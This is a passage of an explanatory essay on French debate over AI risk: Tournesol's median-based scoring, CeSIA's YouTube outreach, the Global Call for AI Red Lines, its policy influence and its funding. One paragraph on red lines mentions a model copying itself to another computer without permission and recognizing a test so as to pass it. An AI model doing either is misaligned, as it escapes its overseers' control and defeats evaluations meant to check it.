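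They propose Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare two YouTube videos at a time and say which deserves a wider audience. Software turns these comparisons into scores. If a contributor prefers video A to B by three points and B to C by two, the software can infer a preference for A over C of about five points without a direct comparison.

It then has to combine the contributors' scores without letting a few of them take over. Suppose 40 honest people give a video 20 points and ten fake accounts give it 100. The average is

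(40 × 20 + 10 × 100) / 50 = 36

so the fake accounts have nearly doubled the score. The median, the middle value when all 50 scores stand in order, is still 20. Tournesol uses a variant of the median for this reason. The method fails if fake accounts outnumber real ones, so it also has to check who its contributors are. A bigger weakness is that Tournesol's recommendations reach a tiny audience compared with YouTube's. It shows that a more secure method can work, but YouTube has little commercial reason to adopt it.

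Hoang and El-Mhamdi think that focusing on future superintelligence leads people to overlook the systems that companies already use to choose what billions of people see. Someone like Fournes could answer that a society can recover from bad recommendations but not from extinction. Hoang and El-Mhamdi could reply that a country whose public debate is open to manipulation will struggle to agree on how to control anything else.

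The disagreement matters in practice because a pause on training frontier models would not change YouTube's algorithm, and a law to secure recommendation algorithms would not limit what OpenAI could train. But people can support both measures, and the two concerns overlap on manipulation, since a model that is good at persuading people would be most dangerous on a platform that is easy to flood with fake accounts.

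### YouTubers and essayists

The largest audience for the argument in French probably came from YouTube. CeSIA says it advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and that one of the resulting videos passed 3 million views in a month. (Segerie later gives the figure as 4 million.) It calculates that the video reached almost 10 percent of the French people who use YouTube, on the assumption that half of the French do:

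3 million / 34 million ≈ 9%

This treats every view as a different person in France. If a quarter of the views came from Belgium, Canada or elsewhere, and each remaining viewer accounted for 1.25 views on average, the audience in France was

3 million × 0.75 / 1.25 = 1.8 million

or about 5 percent. That is still an enormous audience for a subject that few French people had heard an expert discuss, although a view doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

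Thibaut Giraud reached a similar audience on his channel Monsieur Phi, where he also made a critical video about Luc Julia's Senate hearing. He answers the charge of science fiction differently from CeSIA. He devotes much of *La Parole aux machines* to what language models can do and how researchers know it, then treats the danger as one consequence of taking those abilities seriously. This order suits French readers, many of whom have heard that a chatbot is a parrot and would otherwise stop listening. The essayist Flavien Chervet writes more about rivalry between states, and his book *Hyperarme* presents advanced AI as a strategic weapon.

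### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's most successful campaign started with an opinion piece, supported by Yoshua Bengio, on the urgent need to define lines that AI must not cross. In September 2025 the campaign became the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented at the UN General Assembly. CeSIA initiated this call for governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026, and coordinated it with partners abroad.

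Segerie counts more than 200 signatories, including 12 Nobel laureates, and over 300 media mentions. CeSIA's documents give the number of former heads of state among the signatories as either 10 or 11. The list shows that concern about AI extends well beyond a few Californian companies, which helps answer the charge that it is American ideology. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because most Nobel laureates and former heads of state know little about machine learning. The number of mentions is also hard to interpret, since one news agency report can appear on dozens of sites.

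If governments sign an agreement that sets a red line against models that can copy themselves to another computer without permission, they still have to define copying, choose a test, and decide who can stop a company whose model fails. A model could also pass the test and still have the ability, since testers can miss a rare ability and a model may recognize the test.

In February 2026, Segerie ran a workshop on red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi, with officials from the EU, Japan, Brazil and other governments. More than 80 countries sent delegations to the summit, which produced a declaration in seven "chakras". CeSIA titled its newsletter about it *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). By the autumn of 2026, governments had not reached the kind of binding agreement requested in the call.

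### What the campaigners changed

CeSIA has better access to officials than its size would suggest. Segerie has spoken twice at the Senate, once in front of the AI minister, and Arthur Grimonpont presented CeSIA's view to Opecst in April 2026. CeSIA says that a report to the organizers of the Paris summit cited its contribution 11 times. Severe risks still had a minor place at the summit, so the citations are better evidence of how often officials read CeSIA than of how far they followed it.

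CeSIA's part in creating INESIA is hard to judge. CeSIA says it advised the government on a national evaluation body, but Institut Montaigne had proposed something similar, and Britain and the United States already had institutes that could serve as models. At the end of 2024, CeSIA expected LNE to set up the new body, but LNE became only one of INESIA's members.

There is better evidence of CeSIA's influence in Brussels. Segerie says that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word, though nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part in the drafting and others may have made the same recommendations. Stronger evidence is that CeSIA belongs to a group that will help the European Commission's AI Office assess models from 2026 to 2028. Its task there concerns harmful manipulation, which is closer to Hoang's worries than to extinction.

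Training may matter more than any of this, because if France later decides to hire people who can test frontier models, some will already be trained. Segerie says organizers have now run ML4Good more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere, and that former trainees work at the EU's AI Office, at Mistral and at Bengio's organization LawZero.

### Who pays for it

Critics who call AI safety an effective altruist cause can find plenty of support in the history of these groups. Berthet co-founded and ran the movement's French association before he ran EffiSciences. Andréoletti, another co-founder of EffiSciences, also started an effective altruism group at ENS. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that LeCun criticizes for its ties to Anthropic, gave EffiSciences $9,600 to encourage students to work on existential risks. (The foundation has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving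 (2025).)

The grant would have paid for about ten places at a camp, so it was too small to buy control of the organization. CeSIA's later funders are more significant. They include Longview Philanthropy, which has close links to effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic.

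French wariness of this network extends beyond the critical left. Pajot, who wrote Ifri's study of stories about AI, works on digital issues at the foreign ministry's forecasting centre. *Effective Altruism*, published in the foresight journal Futuribles in June 2026, examines how the movement went from philanthropy into the governance of technology.

"American ideology" nonetheless describes CeSIA's funding poorly. Its funders include Longview, which is British, Effektiv Spenden, which is German, a Swedish foundation, and the EU's Erasmus+ programme. CeSIA publishes the names of its main funders. It also demands binding rules and tests that don't depend on companies' goodwill, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have to pay for these along with other companies.

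A more serious criticism is that the same small group teaches the course, writes the textbook, runs the camps and counts the people it has persuaded. If its members shared a mistaken assumption about AI, few of them would be likely to notice. CeSIA partly recognizes the problem. In its funding request on Manifund, it warned that its work might polarize the debate between specialists in AI ethics and in AI safety, and said it invited people with different beliefs to its round tables to avoid this. Mistral and the French data protection authority, CNIL, have attended some of these round tables.

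CeSIA disagrees with LeCun and Mistral mainly over open models. It lists France's support for open-source AI among its concerns because a downloaded copy might help an attacker or spread on its own. Strict limits on releasing weights would barely affect Anthropic but could stop Mistral from publishing its best work. Whether such limits are justified depends on how dangerous those particular models are, not on CeSIA's independence from the big companies.
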